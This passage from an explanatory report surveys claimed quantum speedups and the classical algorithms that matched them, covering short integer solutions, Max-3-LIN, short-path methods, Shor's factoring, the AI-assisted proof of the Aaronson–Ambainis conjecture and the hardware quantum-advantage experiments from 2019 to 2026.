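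This takes (n + 1)² vectors, or 10,201 for n = 100. The first batch can cancel any multiple of u₁ left over at the end, so later batches can ignore that direction. Each batch then needs one vector fewer than the one before, which reduces the total to (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, or 5,151. Finding dependencies that use only about two-thirds of the vectors in a batch reduces it further, to 3,935.

For larger primes, Kothari and colleagues start from a halving trick due to Muhammad Imran and Gábor Ivanyos. Suppose q = 7, so that coefficients run from −3 to 3, and elimination finds 3a + 2b + c = 0. Let u = a + b, the sum of the vectors with coefficients above 1. Subtracting the zero sum changes nothing, so 2u = −a − c and 3u = b − c. Every multiple of u now has a form with coefficients no larger than 1. Combining n + 1 such vectors, as before, halves the bound on the coefficients and squares the number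 of input vectors. Halving again brings the bound to about q/8 and the number of vectors to about n^4. The paper's strongest results use a more general construction, with these requirements (C stands for constants that differ from case to case):

| Problem | Quantum (2021) | Classical (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Subset sum modulo 3 | C·n² random vectors | about n²/3 vectors, any input |
| Subset sum modulo a fixed prime q > 3 | C·n^(q−1) random vectors | about C·n^(q/2) random vectors |
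| SIS^∞, constant k | coefficients up to (q − k)/2; C·q⁴ log q·n^k random vectors | coefficients up to q/(2k); C·n^k vectors, any input |
| k − 1 forbidden coefficient values | C·q⁴ log q·n^k random vectors | C·log q·n² random vectors if q > 4^(k−1); never more than C·log q·n^k |

For q = 101 and k = 3, the quantum algorithm finds coefficients with absolute value at most 49, where the largest possible is 50. The classical algorithm keeps them to at most 16. It also avoids the factor q⁴ log q, which is about 5 × 10^8 here. For the subset problem modulo 3, the classical running time grows roughly as n^3.4 and the quantum one at least as n^4.7. The classical algorithm is therefore both simpler and faster, so not even a polynomial quantum advantage remains. Unlike Tang's algorithm, it does not imitate the quantum one.

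### An answer from 2007

When Chen and colleagues announced a speedup for the modulo-3 problem, an efficient classical algorithm already existed. It was one step of a quantum algorithm that Ivanyos, Luc Sanselme and Miklos Santha published in 2007 for an unrelated problem about hidden symmetries. That step solves equations of the form h₁x₁² + h₂x₂² + … = 0. Modulo 3, a square is always 0 or 1, so solving such an equation means choosing a subset of the vectors h₁, h₂, … that sums to zero. The method needs (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 vectors, the same number as the improved version above. Ivanyos and others extended it to other primes in 2017 and 2024, although those versions need many more vectors.

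The 2021 paper also missed an earlier result on another problem from lattice cryptography, a variant of the dihedral coset problem. After the first version appeared, Ivanyos told Chen and colleagues about a 2018 quantum algorithm for the same parameters, and they added a comparison with it. In both cases the missing result was in a paper whose title and purpose were about a different topic. Kothari and colleagues acknowledge using Gemini and ChatGPT to search the literature and suggest proof strategies. If tools like these make such results easier to find, claims of this kind may not last as long.

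*Exponential quantum speedup for F₃ⁿ-Subset-Sum?* (2026) gives a deterministic classical algorithm for worst-case subset sums modulo q, whereas Kothari and colleagues' algorithm needed random vectors for primes above 3. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) uses the 2017 classical theorem in a new quantum algorithm.

These algorithms do not threaten Dilithium. A comparable SIS^∞ instance has n = 1,280, about 2,400 vectors and coefficients limited to about q/8. The classical algorithms need on the order of n^4 vectors for that limit, or nearly three trillion. Chen and colleagues had already said that their quantum algorithm does not threaten Dilithium, and it also needs far more vectors than the scheme provides.

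### Max-3-LIN: a better answer in the same time

In an earlier case, the quantum claim lasted less than five months. The problem, called Max-E3LIN2 or Max-3XOR, is to choose values for a set of bits that satisfy as many equations as possible, where each equation specifies whether the sum of three of the bits is even or odd. Random guessing satisfies half the equations on average, and for general instances it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above half. However, Johan Håstad showed in 2000 how to satisfy a fraction 1/2 + c/D, for some constant c, when each bit appears in at most D equations.

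In *A Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm Applied to a Bounded Occurrence Constraint Problem* (2014), Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann improved this to 1/2 + 1/(22·D^(3/4)) with their quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA), which alternates between two simple operations on the qubits and then measures them. It was perhaps the first quantum algorithm to guarantee a better approximation for such a problem than the best known classical one, and it attracted much attention. LaRose dates the quantum paper to 18 December 2014 and the classical reply to 13 May 2015.

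The reply, *Beating the random assignment on constraint satisfaction problems of bounded degree* (Barak, Moitra and colleagues, 2015), gives a classical algorithm that satisfies a 1/2 + c/√D fraction of the equations. The algorithm makes two copies of every bit and rewrites the equations so that each contains one bit from copy Y and two from copy Z. It sets copy Z at random. Each bit in copy Y then appears in up to D equations, each of which holds for one value of the bit and fails for the other, and the algorithm picks the value that satisfies more of them. The split behaves much like D coin tosses, where the larger side typically exceeds half by about √D, so the gain as a fraction of D is about 1/√D. A final random step merges the two copies and keeps, on average, a third of the gain.

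No algorithm can improve this guarantee except in its constant, because on some instances no assignment does better than 1/2 plus a constant over √D. The quantum team answered on 25 June 2015 with a sharper analysis of their own algorithm, which guarantees 1/2 + 1/(101·√D·ln D). This bound falls toward 1/2 more slowly than their original one as D grows, but it is higher only when D exceeds about 42 million. They also showed that on typical instances, where each equation is even or odd at random, QAOA reaches about 1/2 + 0.175/√D. That is 51.8% at D = 100, and it falls toward 1/2 at the same rate as the classical guarantee.

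In *Classical and Quantum Bounded Depth Approximation Algorithms*, Hastings (2019) found a one-step classical algorithm that outperforms one-step QAOA on a related problem, Max-Cut, for every graph without triangles.

This case should count as a quantum advantage erased by a better classical algorithm, but not as a failed exponential speedup. Both algorithms run in polynomial time, and their answers differed in quality by a power of D. One could recast the result as a speedup by fixing a target of 1/2 + 1/(22·D^(3/4)), which only the quantum algorithm was then known to reach in polynomial time. But the 2014 paper did not claim that a classical computer would need exponential time to reach it.

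### Short-path algorithms and a quadratic limit

The third case is exact optimization, where every known algorithm takes exponential time and the baseline is quantum search, which takes 2^(n/2) steps. Hastings proposed short-path quantum algorithms in 2018, and Alexander Dalzell and three colleagues gave a cleaner analysis in 2023. Under certain conditions, these algorithms take 2^((1−c)n/2) steps for some c > 0, which is more than a quadratic improvement on 2^n. But the same conditions might also allow a faster classical algorithm.

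*Dequantizing Short-Path Quantum Algorithms* (Le Gall and Tamaki, 2026) gives classical algorithms that take 2^((1−c′)n) steps under the same conditions as the quantum ones, with c′ larger than the constant c in the quantum bound. For Max-E3LIN2 with arbitrary weights on the equations, the condition is that good assignments are rare. If at most 2^(n/2) assignments achieve half the best possible gain over random guessing, the quantum bound is 2^(0.492n) and the classical bound is 2^(0.586n).

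The classical method first draws about 2^(0.586n) random assignments, enough to make it likely that one of them achieves half the best gain and also lies close to the optimum. Because good assignments are rare, only about 2^(0.086n) of the draws achieve half the best gain. The algorithm searches only around those draws, checking roughly 2^(0.414n) nearby assignments for each, which adds 2^(0.5n) steps in total.

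In this example the quantum algorithm is still faster, but by far less than a quadratic factor. With Hoefler and colleagues' 10^10 slowdown per operation, it would overtake the classical method at about n = 354, where the classical method needs more than 10^62 steps. Le Gall and Tamaki also apply quantum search to their own method, which restores a quadratic speedup and gives a better quantum algorithm than the original. Their classical algorithm is also an advance for some instances of Max-3-SAT, another standard optimization problem. The claim that failed was of a super-quadratic speedup, and nobody had claimed an exponential one.

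### How much anyone had looked

In each case the quantum result applied to a problem, or a range of a problem, that few people had tried to solve classically. This was true even of SIS^∞, which cryptographers depend on. Chen and colleagues noted in 2021 that Dilithium's designers had said the problem had not been studied in depth, and that most of the attacks the designers considered were meant for a different measure of length. Chen and colleagues knew of only one algorithm that exploited the infinity norm, and it worked only when q was a product of many small factors. Cryptographers had also concentrated on instances with few vectors, which are the ones their schemes use, while the quantum algorithm works only when there are a great many.

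The best classical guarantee for Max-E3LIN2 had not improved in fourteen years, until the quantum paper prompted ten researchers to work on the problem. The conditions for the short-path speedup came from the analysis of the quantum algorithm, so there was hardly any classical work to compare it with.

How long a claim has stood is weak evidence by itself. The SIS^∞ claim lasted four years and the Max-E3LIN2 claim five months, which probably reflects when capable people took an interest more than how hard the classical problems were. Ryan O'Donnell is an author of both replies. A forecaster learns more by asking who has looked for a classical method at the parameters where the quantum algorithm works, and whether they reported any failures. Failed attempts rarely become papers, so the published record makes these claims look more fragile than they are.

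Kothari and colleagues reported that their classical methods failed to match decoded quantum interferometry and an algorithm by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry, which both use the same reduction as the SIS^∞ algorithm. These two quantum algorithms work with a number of vectors only proportional to n, while the classical methods need at least about n². For the main problem that decoded quantum interferometry solves, *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) still lists no polynomial-time classical match.

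## Quantum speedups that have held, and why structure matters

Classical algorithms now match quantum ones for recommendations, clustering and short integer solutions, but nobody has published a classical algorithm that matches Shor's for factoring. Factoring contains a repeating pattern that quantum interference can detect but that no known classical algorithm can find quickly. Researchers have long suspected that exponential speedups need a pattern of this kind, and a November 2026 proof confirmed it for one well-defined class of problems.

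### Factoring by finding a period

To factor a number N, Shor's algorithm picks a smaller number a that shares no factor with N and finds the period r with which the remainders of a, a², a³ and so on repeat after division by N. For N = 21 and a = 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1 and then repeat, so r is 6. Since 2^6 leaves remainder 1, 21 divides 2^6 − 1, which equals (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1) = 7 × 9. Neither 7 nor 9 is a multiple of 21, so each must share a factor with it, and Euclid's algorithm finds those factors, 7 and 3. If r is odd or one of the two bracketed terms is a multiple of N, the algorithm tries another a. At least half of the choices work when N is a product of two different odd primes.

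An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the period, r. For a 2,048-bit N, r can have hundreds of digits, and the remainders look random until they repeat.

For N = 21, the quantum computer starts with a register in an equal superposition of all x from 0 to 511, since the register has to hold numbers up to about N². It computes the remainder of 2^x after division by 21 in a second register and measures that register. If the result is 4, the first register now holds a superposition of the x that give 4, which are 2, 8, 14, 20 and so on. Measuring the first register now would return one of these at random, and the next run could leave a different set, so repeated runs would not reveal the spacing.

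Instead the algorithm applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except near multiples of 512/6, or about 85.3. A measurement might give 427. The only fraction very close to 427/512 with a denominator of 21 or less is 5/6, so r is 6. An unlucky outcome such as 256 gives 1/2, whose denominator is only a divisor of r, so the computer runs the procedure again.

With schoolbook arithmetic this takes roughly n³ operations for an n-bit number, or about 10^10 at 2,048 bits. The best classical method, the number field sieve, doesn't look for the period. It collects a huge number of relations between numbers that split into small primes, and combines them into two squares with the same remainder, so that N divides (x − y)(x + y). Its running time grows roughly as

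exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

which is about 2^117, or 10^35, at 2,048 bits.

Shor's speedup is correct and no published classical algorithm matches it, but quantum hardware is nowhere near able to use it. *Is RSA broken?*, an anonymous site that tracks factoring records, lists 21 as the largest number a quantum computer has factored with Shor's algorithm. It also cites Craig Gidney's 2025 estimate that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take fewer than a million noisy qubits.

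### The 2026 factoring records

In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used classical computers to factor RSA-260, an 862-bit number from an old public challenge. RSA-896 followed 16 days later, as Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored it by having Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

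These records changed the effort required but not the asymptotic running time. *Is RSA broken?* describes them as GPU versions of the number field sieve with no new mathematics, and the amount of computation they used is consistent with that. The formula above predicts that RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. The site puts RSA-260 at 13.5 GPU-years, and RSA-896 took about 2.2 times as much, which is close to the prediction for two teams with different set-ups. By the same formula, RSA-2048 is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder than RSA-896 and would take about 10^12 GPU-years.

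In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found two ways to make attacks on older 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. The cheaper attacks can matter a great deal to anyone still using 1,024-bit keys, but they don't change the exponential gap between the sieve and Shor's algorithm.

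In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post of 25 November, Aaronson (2026) was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories were holding back results that break deployed cryptosystems, but much less sure what those results were. If they included a polynomial-time classical factoring method, the best-known exponential quantum speedup would disappear. Three decades without such a method is good evidence about what human cryptographers can find, but weaker evidence about what AI systems will find. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had also withstood decades of attacks before October 2026.

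### Where the gap is a theorem

No such discovery can affect Simon's problem, because the gap in the number of queries is proven. Another example is the glued-trees problem, which Andrew Childs and five colleagues introduced in 2003. It uses two binary trees of depth n, with the leaves of one joined to the leaves of the other by a random cycle. Each junction has a long random name, and a black box, given a junction's name, returns the names of its neighbours. The task is to find the name of one root given the name of the other.

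A classical walker gets to the middle easily, because at each junction two of the three paths lead there. After the middle, two of the three paths lead back, and the walker can't tell from the names which ones. Childs and colleagues proved that any classical algorithm needs at least about 2^(n/6) queries. A quantum walk spreads evenly over all the junctions at the same distance from the start, so it behaves like a walk on a line of 2n + 2 positions and reaches the far root in polynomial time.

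As with Simon's problem, the proof holds only if algorithms can access the maze solely through a black box. So the provable speedups are mostly for artificial problems, and no one has proved that classical algorithms can't match the quantum algorithms people would pay to use.

### Quantum chemistry

The quantum speedup for simulating how a quantum system changes over time is among the safest of the unproved ones. Any quantum circuit can be built into the evolution of some quantum system, so a fast classical method for simulating such systems could simulate every quantum computer, including one running Shor's algorithm. But chemists usually want a molecule's ground-state energy, and researchers dispute whether quantum computers offer an exponential speedup for finding it.

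Markus Reiher, Matthias Troyer and colleagues made the best-known case for a quantum speedup in chemistry in 2017, when they worked out how a quantum computer could help to explain the iron–molybdenum cofactor. Bacteria use this cluster of metal atoms to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, and its electrons interact so strongly that standard classical approximations are unreliable. Theory gives the case some support. Gharibian and Le Gall showed that, even with a good initial guess at the ground state, estimating its energy to high precision is as hard as any problem a quantum computer can solve efficiently.

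Critics of the claimed speedup focus on the initial guess. The quantum algorithm returns the ground-state energy with a probability equal to the squared overlap between the guess and the true state. If a molecule has 100 nearly independent parts and the squared overlap is 0.9 for each, the probability is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000, and it keeps shrinking exponentially as the molecule grows. In *Evaluating the evidence for exponential quantum advantage in ground-state quantum chemistry* (2023), Seunghoon Lee, Garnet Chan and colleagues found that, across a series of iron–sulphur clusters that included the cofactor, the overlap of simple guesses fell roughly exponentially with the number of metal atoms.

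Better guesses are possible, but the molecular features that make a good guess easy to prepare also tend to help classical methods. Lee and colleagues tested a range of those methods and concluded that evidence for an exponential advantage across chemistry had yet to be found, though they did not rule out polynomial gains.

The two sides differ partly because the hardness theorem covers the worst case, including systems built to imitate circuits, while Lee and colleagues asked about the molecules chemists study. Their evidence is numerical and extrapolates from systems small enough to compute, so there could still be a class of molecules that classical methods can't handle. Until someone identifies one, a forecaster should not assume an exponential gain for ground states. A quadratic gain would not be enough, given Hoefler and colleagues' estimate of how slow quantum hardware will be.

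### Two newer candidates

Two relatives of the quantum algorithm for short integer solutions have escaped the classical methods of Kothari and colleagues.

One example is decoded quantum interferometry, which Stephen Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its main application is a problem called optimal polynomial intersection. For a prime p, each x from 1 to p − 1 has a list of about half the values modulo p. The task is to find a polynomial with k coefficients whose value at x is on that x's list for as many x as possible.

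A random polynomial satisfies about half of the lists. A classical computer can do better by choosing k of the points, picking an allowed value at each, and fitting the polynomial through them. If k is a tenth of p, this satisfies 10% of the lists for certain and about half of the rest by chance, for a total of about 55%. That was the best result Jordan and colleagues knew how to get classically in polynomial time, and the quantum algorithm reaches about 71.8%.

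With p = 521 and k = 52, for example, the quantum algorithm should satisfy about 373 of the 520 lists and the classical one about 286. By a binomial estimate, the classical method would need about 3 × 10^15 runs to match the quantum result by chance, and about 10^30 with twice as many points.

The quantum algorithm prepares a superposition of polynomials in which those that satisfy more lists have larger amplitudes. To build it, the computer must solve a decoding problem in superposition, working out from a short checksum which positions of a message contain errors. The speedup depends on a fast decoder. The checksum comes from a Reed–Solomon code, the polynomial-based code used on compact discs, and engineers have had fast decoders for it since the 1960s. Optimal polynomial intersection has algebraic structure but no hidden period.

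The other algorithm is by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry. The task is to find a codeword, a sequence of symbols that obeys the rules of a certain error-correcting code, for which a random function outputs 1 when given any of the symbols and its position. A classical computer can easily check a proposed answer. Yamakawa and Zhandry proved that if the function is a black box, a quantum computer can find an answer with polynomially many queries, while a classical one needs exponentially many. Replacing the black box with a cryptographic hash function, a public program whose output looks random, gives a concrete problem. The proof no longer applies to that problem, though Kothari and colleagues write that the exponential gap presumably remains.

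Both problems, like short integer solution, can be rewritten as a search for allowed coefficients that make a weighted sum of vectors zero. The classical algorithms of 2025 need about n batches of n vectors, where n is the length of each vector, but the newer problems provide only enough vectors for a few batches. For allowed sets of arbitrary shape, the classical guarantees also require each set to leave out a fixed number of values. In the newer problems each set leaves out about half the values, and Kothari and colleagues remark that the problem seems quite hard unless nearly every value is allowed.

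As of late 2026, no one had overturned either speedup. But the one for optimal polynomial intersection was only about two years old, and the short integer solution claim lasted four years before it failed. No classical algorithm can ever remove the speedup in the black-box version of the Yamakawa–Zhandry result.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could have an exponential advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits. They used the query model, which counts only reads of the input. Their 2008 conjecture implies that, on most strings, an ordinary computer can estimate the quantum computer's probability of answering yes with only polynomially more reads.

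An older result shows that after T quantum reads this probability is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial with variance v and degree d has a bit whose influence is at least a fixed power of v/d, however long the string is.

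PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, gives an example on four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influences of x₁ and x₂ are 0.02 each, and that of x₃ is 0.01. A classical computer predicting f should therefore read x₄. If x₄ is 1, the average of f over the other bits is 0.7, and the variance drops from 0.0725 to 0.01. The simulation of a quantum algorithm repeats this step, reading and fixing the most influential bit until the polynomial is nearly constant.

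Before 2026, the best general bound on the influence shrank exponentially with the degree, which was too weak for this purpose. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the conjecture in 2019. Aaronson (2019), in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, welcomed it before he had studied it carefully. Keller and Klein later withdrew the proof.

The successful proof appears in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026). Instances of a non-public Anthropic model, which David Turturean ran at Physical Superintelligence, produced a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. This proof gave a bound of (v/d)^22, which the models later improved to (v/d)^7.

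The argument assigns a weight to each bit of every input, so that changing any group of bits changes the polynomial by at most the group's total weight. Earlier work showed that such weights always exist with a total of about d². Turturean's new inequality shows that a function with such a small total weight at every input must have an influential bit.

Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) rewrote the argument for other researchers within days, in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) published a shorter proof, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, on 10 November, four days after the announcement. They had spent four months on the same route with ChatGPT's help and lacked one ingredient, which Turturean's inequality supplied.

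The theorem is about growth rates, and its explicit bound is enormous. The classical algorithm needs at most (4T)^8 × ε^−14 × δ^−8 reads, where T is the number of quantum reads, ε is the allowed error and δ is the share of strings on which it may fail. For ten quantum reads and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 6.6 × 10^34 reads. Huffstutler and colleagues give a different bound for problems defined on only a fraction of all strings. If that fraction is a tenth, and the classical algorithm may be wrong on a tenth of those strings, their bound for ten quantum reads is about 10^10, ignoring a constant factor.

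### What the theorem rules out

The same formula permits an exponential quantum speedup for Simon's problem. Huffstutler and colleagues' bound grows as the inverse square of the share of inputs on which the problem is defined, and for Simon's problem this share is tiny. The input is a table of function values that must contain the hidden shift s. About one table in 1,400 qualifies for 3-bit strings and one in 2.4 billion for 4-bit strings, and the share keeps shrinking rapidly for longer strings. Shor's periodic sequences are similarly rare.

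This gives a quick test for a new claim. Anyone who announces an algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads than any classical method, and says it works on a substantial share of all possible inputs, is either wrong or using one of those terms loosely. Changing the distribution of inputs a little does not help. Girish, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, showed that the same conclusion follows when each bit is 1 with some fixed probability other than a half, or when every string has the same fixed proportion of 1s.

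However, the test would have caught none of the failures described so far. The short integer solution problem has random inputs, but the task is to find a solution rather than answer yes or no, and the quantum algorithm reads the whole input. The recommendation algorithm returns a sample from low-rank data, and low rank is a rare structure. The Yamakawa–Zhandry problem shows how much the type of question matters, because the task is again to find a solution, and the exponential gap in queries is proven even though the input is completely random.

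Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that the theorem excludes only a kind of speedup that most experts already doubted. It has no effect on Shor's algorithm, or on simulating physics and chemistry, which generally doesn't involve black boxes. Aaronson was replying to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had told his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead".

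The theorem also covers only the number of reads, not total running time, as Swayne (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The classical simulation reads few bits, but finding the most influential bit could take exponentially long. Aaronson and Ambainis showed that this search would be fast if P equalled P^#P, meaning that a computer could count the solutions to a logic puzzle about as easily as check one. Hardly anyone believes that, so a quantum computer may well keep an exponential lead in time on random inputs even though it has none in reads. According to Blanc and colleagues, proving a quantum advantage on most inputs with access to a random black box would now require proving a version of that advantage without the box.

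The theorem implies only that structured inputs are where to look for exponential speedups. Structure is far from sufficient. The lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography are highly structured, but Blanc and colleagues describe them as apparently resistant to efficient quantum algorithms as well as classical ones.

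## Quantum hardware experiments and the classical simulations that followed

Shor's and Simon's speedups are statements about how running times grow, and nobody needs a quantum computer to check them. The quantum advantage claims that companies and universities have made since 2019 each concern one machine doing one task at one size. News reports often describe these as exponential speedups, but the claims don't include a growth rate.

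Matching a quantum experiment on a classical computer at one size does not refute the claimed growth rate of the speedup, and most of the simulation methods below still take exponentially longer as circuits grow. A growing lead alone does not establish quantum advantage, because a five-qubit device would already meet that standard, as Hangleiter (2026) points out in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*. Hangleiter, a physicist, counts an experiment if a programmable device performs a task fixed in advance, its lead over classical computers widens as the problem grows, and no classical machine of the day can do the task at that size. Classical simulations have mostly challenged whether experiments meet the last condition.

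### Google's 2019 experiment

In October 2019 Google reported quantum advantage for its Sycamore processor, which had 53 working qubits, on a task called random circuit sampling. Google's team drew a random sequence of gates, 20 cycles long, ran it and measured all the qubits, which gives a string of 53 bits. They repeated the run and measurement a million times in 200 seconds. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to return strings with the right probabilities. The strings are nearly useless, but Google chose the task because it suits a noisy quantum computer and is about as hard as possible for a classical one.

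The cross-entropy benchmark (XEB) scores the output by taking the average ideal probability of the strings the machine returned, multiplying it by the number of possible strings (2^53) and subtracting 1. Strings generated by coin tosses score 0. A perfect machine scores 1 because it favours likely strings, and the ones it returns are on average twice as probable as a string picked at random. If the noise is weak enough, XEB roughly equals the fidelity, which measures how close the machine's quantum state is to the intended one and is about the share of runs without an error.

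Sycamore scored about 0.2%. Each of its 430 two-qubit gates failed about 0.6% of the time and each measurement about 4%, so fewer than one run in a hundred completed those steps without an error, and errors in the single-qubit gates reduced the share further. In effect, about 2,000 of the million strings came from the right distribution and the rest were noise. Google could not compute the score of its hardest circuits directly, because that requires the probabilities that are hard to calculate, so it estimated the score from smaller and simplified circuits.

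Google also estimated that Summit, then the fastest supercomputer, would need 10,000 years for the same job. That figure assumed one simulation method and was not a lower bound on the classical runtime.

### From 10,000 years to minutes

Researchers at IBM, which built Summit, replied within days that the machine could do the simulation in two and a half days. The full quantum state of 53 qubits has 2^53 amplitudes, which take up 72 petabytes at eight bytes each. That is far more than Summit's memory could hold, but it would fit on its disks. Nobody ran the simulation, and with a few more qubits the state would no longer have fit on disk.

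The methods that overtook Sycamore treat a circuit as a tensor network. Each gate becomes a small table of numbers, and links between the tables represent qubits passing from one gate to the next. Multiplying all the tables together, which physicists call contracting the network, gives the amplitude of an output string, and so its probability. The order of multiplication greatly affects the number of calculations. Multiplying a row of 1,000 numbers by two 1,000 × 1,000 tables takes two million multiplications if one starts with the row, but more than a billion if one multiplies the two tables first. In a large circuit, a bad order produces intermediate tables too large for any computer to store. Much of the progress after 2019 came from finding better orders.

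Noise in the quantum hardware also makes classical simulation easier, because the simulation only has to match the hardware's low fidelity. If a tensor network is too large to contract directly, a programmer can set one link to 0 and contract, set it to 1 and contract again, then add the results. Leaving out one of the two contractions halves the work and roughly halves the fidelity. Doing this to eight links keeps one combination in 256, for a fidelity of about 0.4%, or twice Sycamore's 0.2%. Hangleiter notes that with the best known methods, a simulation at 0.2% fidelity takes about 0.2% of the computation an exact one needs.

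In 2021 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang used this approach to draw a million independent samples with a fidelity of about 0.37%, in 15 hours on 512 graphics processors (GPUs). By 2024 another team had used 1,432 GPUs to sample seven times faster than Sycamore. Google had therefore overestimated the time a classical computer would need by a factor of about ten billion. Researchers have also computed the true score of Google's samples by classical simulation, and it agreed with Google's 2019 estimate within the error bars.

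### Eleven claims

LaRose sorted the eleven quantum advantage claims made up to 2024 by how well they had held up. In the table, "refuted" means that a classical computer has simulated the experiment faster than the quantum device ran it, and "weakly refuted" means that an accessible classical computer probably could. "Challenged" means that the claim has been questioned or that simulating the experiment now takes much less computation. USTC is the University of Science and Technology of China.

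| Year | Machine and task | LaRose's label | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google, random circuits, 53 qubits | Refuted | Simulated |
| 2020 | USTC, photons | Weakly refuted | Simulated |
| 2021 | USTC, photons, larger | Weakly refuted | Simulated |
| 2021 | USTC, random circuits, 56 qubits | Challenged | Within reach, not simulated |
| 2021 | USTC, random circuits, 60 qubits | Challenged | Not simulated |
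| 2022 | Xanadu, photons | Weakly refuted | Simulated |
| 2023 | Google, random circuits, up to 70 qubits | Unrefuted | Not simulated |
| 2023 | USTC, photons, larger again | Weakly refuted | Simulated |
| 2023 | IBM, model of a magnet, 127 qubits | Refuted | Simulated |
| 2024 | D-Wave, magnetic materials | Unrefuted | Matched on some problems |
| 2024 | Quantinuum, random circuits, 56 qubits | Unrefuted | Not simulated |

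The four weak refutations all come from one algorithm, by Changhun Oh and colleagues. The photonic machines send squeezed light through a network of beam splitters and count the photons at each exit. Without losses, predicting the counts would be extremely hard. But the machines lost around half of their photons or more, and squeezed light that has suffered heavy losses behaves like much weaker squeezed light plus random noise. A classical computer can produce the noise by drawing random numbers, so the algorithm's tensor network only has to handle the weaker squeezed light. Machines with more photons were not much harder to simulate as long as they lost so many of them. Because the experiments shared this weakness, their refutations are closer to one event than to four. Hangleiter now counts every photonic experiment of this kind as simulated except a 2025 one with 3,050 photons.

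In a 2023 experiment that lasted about two weeks, IBM used its 127-qubit Eagle chip to follow the spins in a simple model of a magnet. It reported averages such as the magnetisation instead of samples. To compensate for noise, the team deliberately amplified it and extrapolated the results back to zero noise. IBM called this evidence of "utility" and did not use the word "advantage", though LaRose counts it as an advantage experiment. According to Quantum Benchmark Zoo's *Quantum simulation (Supremacy)*, each data point took four or eight hours, depending on the quantity measured, and IBM thought it could cut this to five minutes.

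Two classical simulations of the experiment appeared before the end of the month. Tomislav Begušić and Garnet Chan traced the quantity IBM had measured backwards through the circuit as a sum of simple terms, dropping those too small to matter. Their simulation ran on a single laptop core, faster than IBM's five-minute figure. Joseph Tindall and colleagues used the chip's sparse layout, in which each qubit touches only two or three others and the shortest closed loops have twelve qubits. A tensor network with this layout is almost a tree, and trees are easy to contract. Averages are generally easier to simulate than samples, because an average may depend on only a small part of what the quantum state contains.

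### D-Wave and Google's echoes

D-Wave builds quantum annealers, whose qubits evolve together under changing magnetic fields instead of going through a sequence of gates. In a paper first released in 2024 and published in *Science* in March 2025, its researchers simulated how disordered magnets called spin glasses respond to a sudden change. They estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need nearly a million years to match their results in the hardest cases.

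Two groups replied the same month. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo used a variational method, which adjusts a compact formula for the quantum state until it follows the dynamics closely. Tindall and colleagues extended their tensor networks to two- and three-dimensional grids, and *Science* published that work in 2026. D-Wave's researchers answered that neither group had covered the full range of problems in D-Wave's paper. *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* (Hernández, 2026), published in Physics World in August, reported that the tensor-network computation was more accurate than the annealer for some spin glasses. D-Wave's general claim that its machine outruns every classical method now has clear counterexamples, but none among its hardest cases.

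Google made its next major claim in October 2025, with an experiment called Quantum Echoes. Its Willow chip ran a random circuit forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit in reverse, and measured how far the disturbance had spread. Google put the run time at 2.1 hours on Willow and 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer, a factor of 13,000. The result is a number that a second quantum computer could reproduce, unlike the individual strings produced by random sampling. Hangleiter calls the task arguably more natural than sampling and says the claim has "spawned quite a debate", but does not settle it. The claimed speedup is far smaller than the error in Google's 2019 estimate, so a better classical method could erase it more easily.

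### IBM's claims of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 IBM announced three demonstrations with outside partners in *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*. All three were meant to solve the problem of how to trust an answer that no classical computer can check, which had troubled random circuit sampling. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the best documented of the three, an experiment with the University of Chicago.

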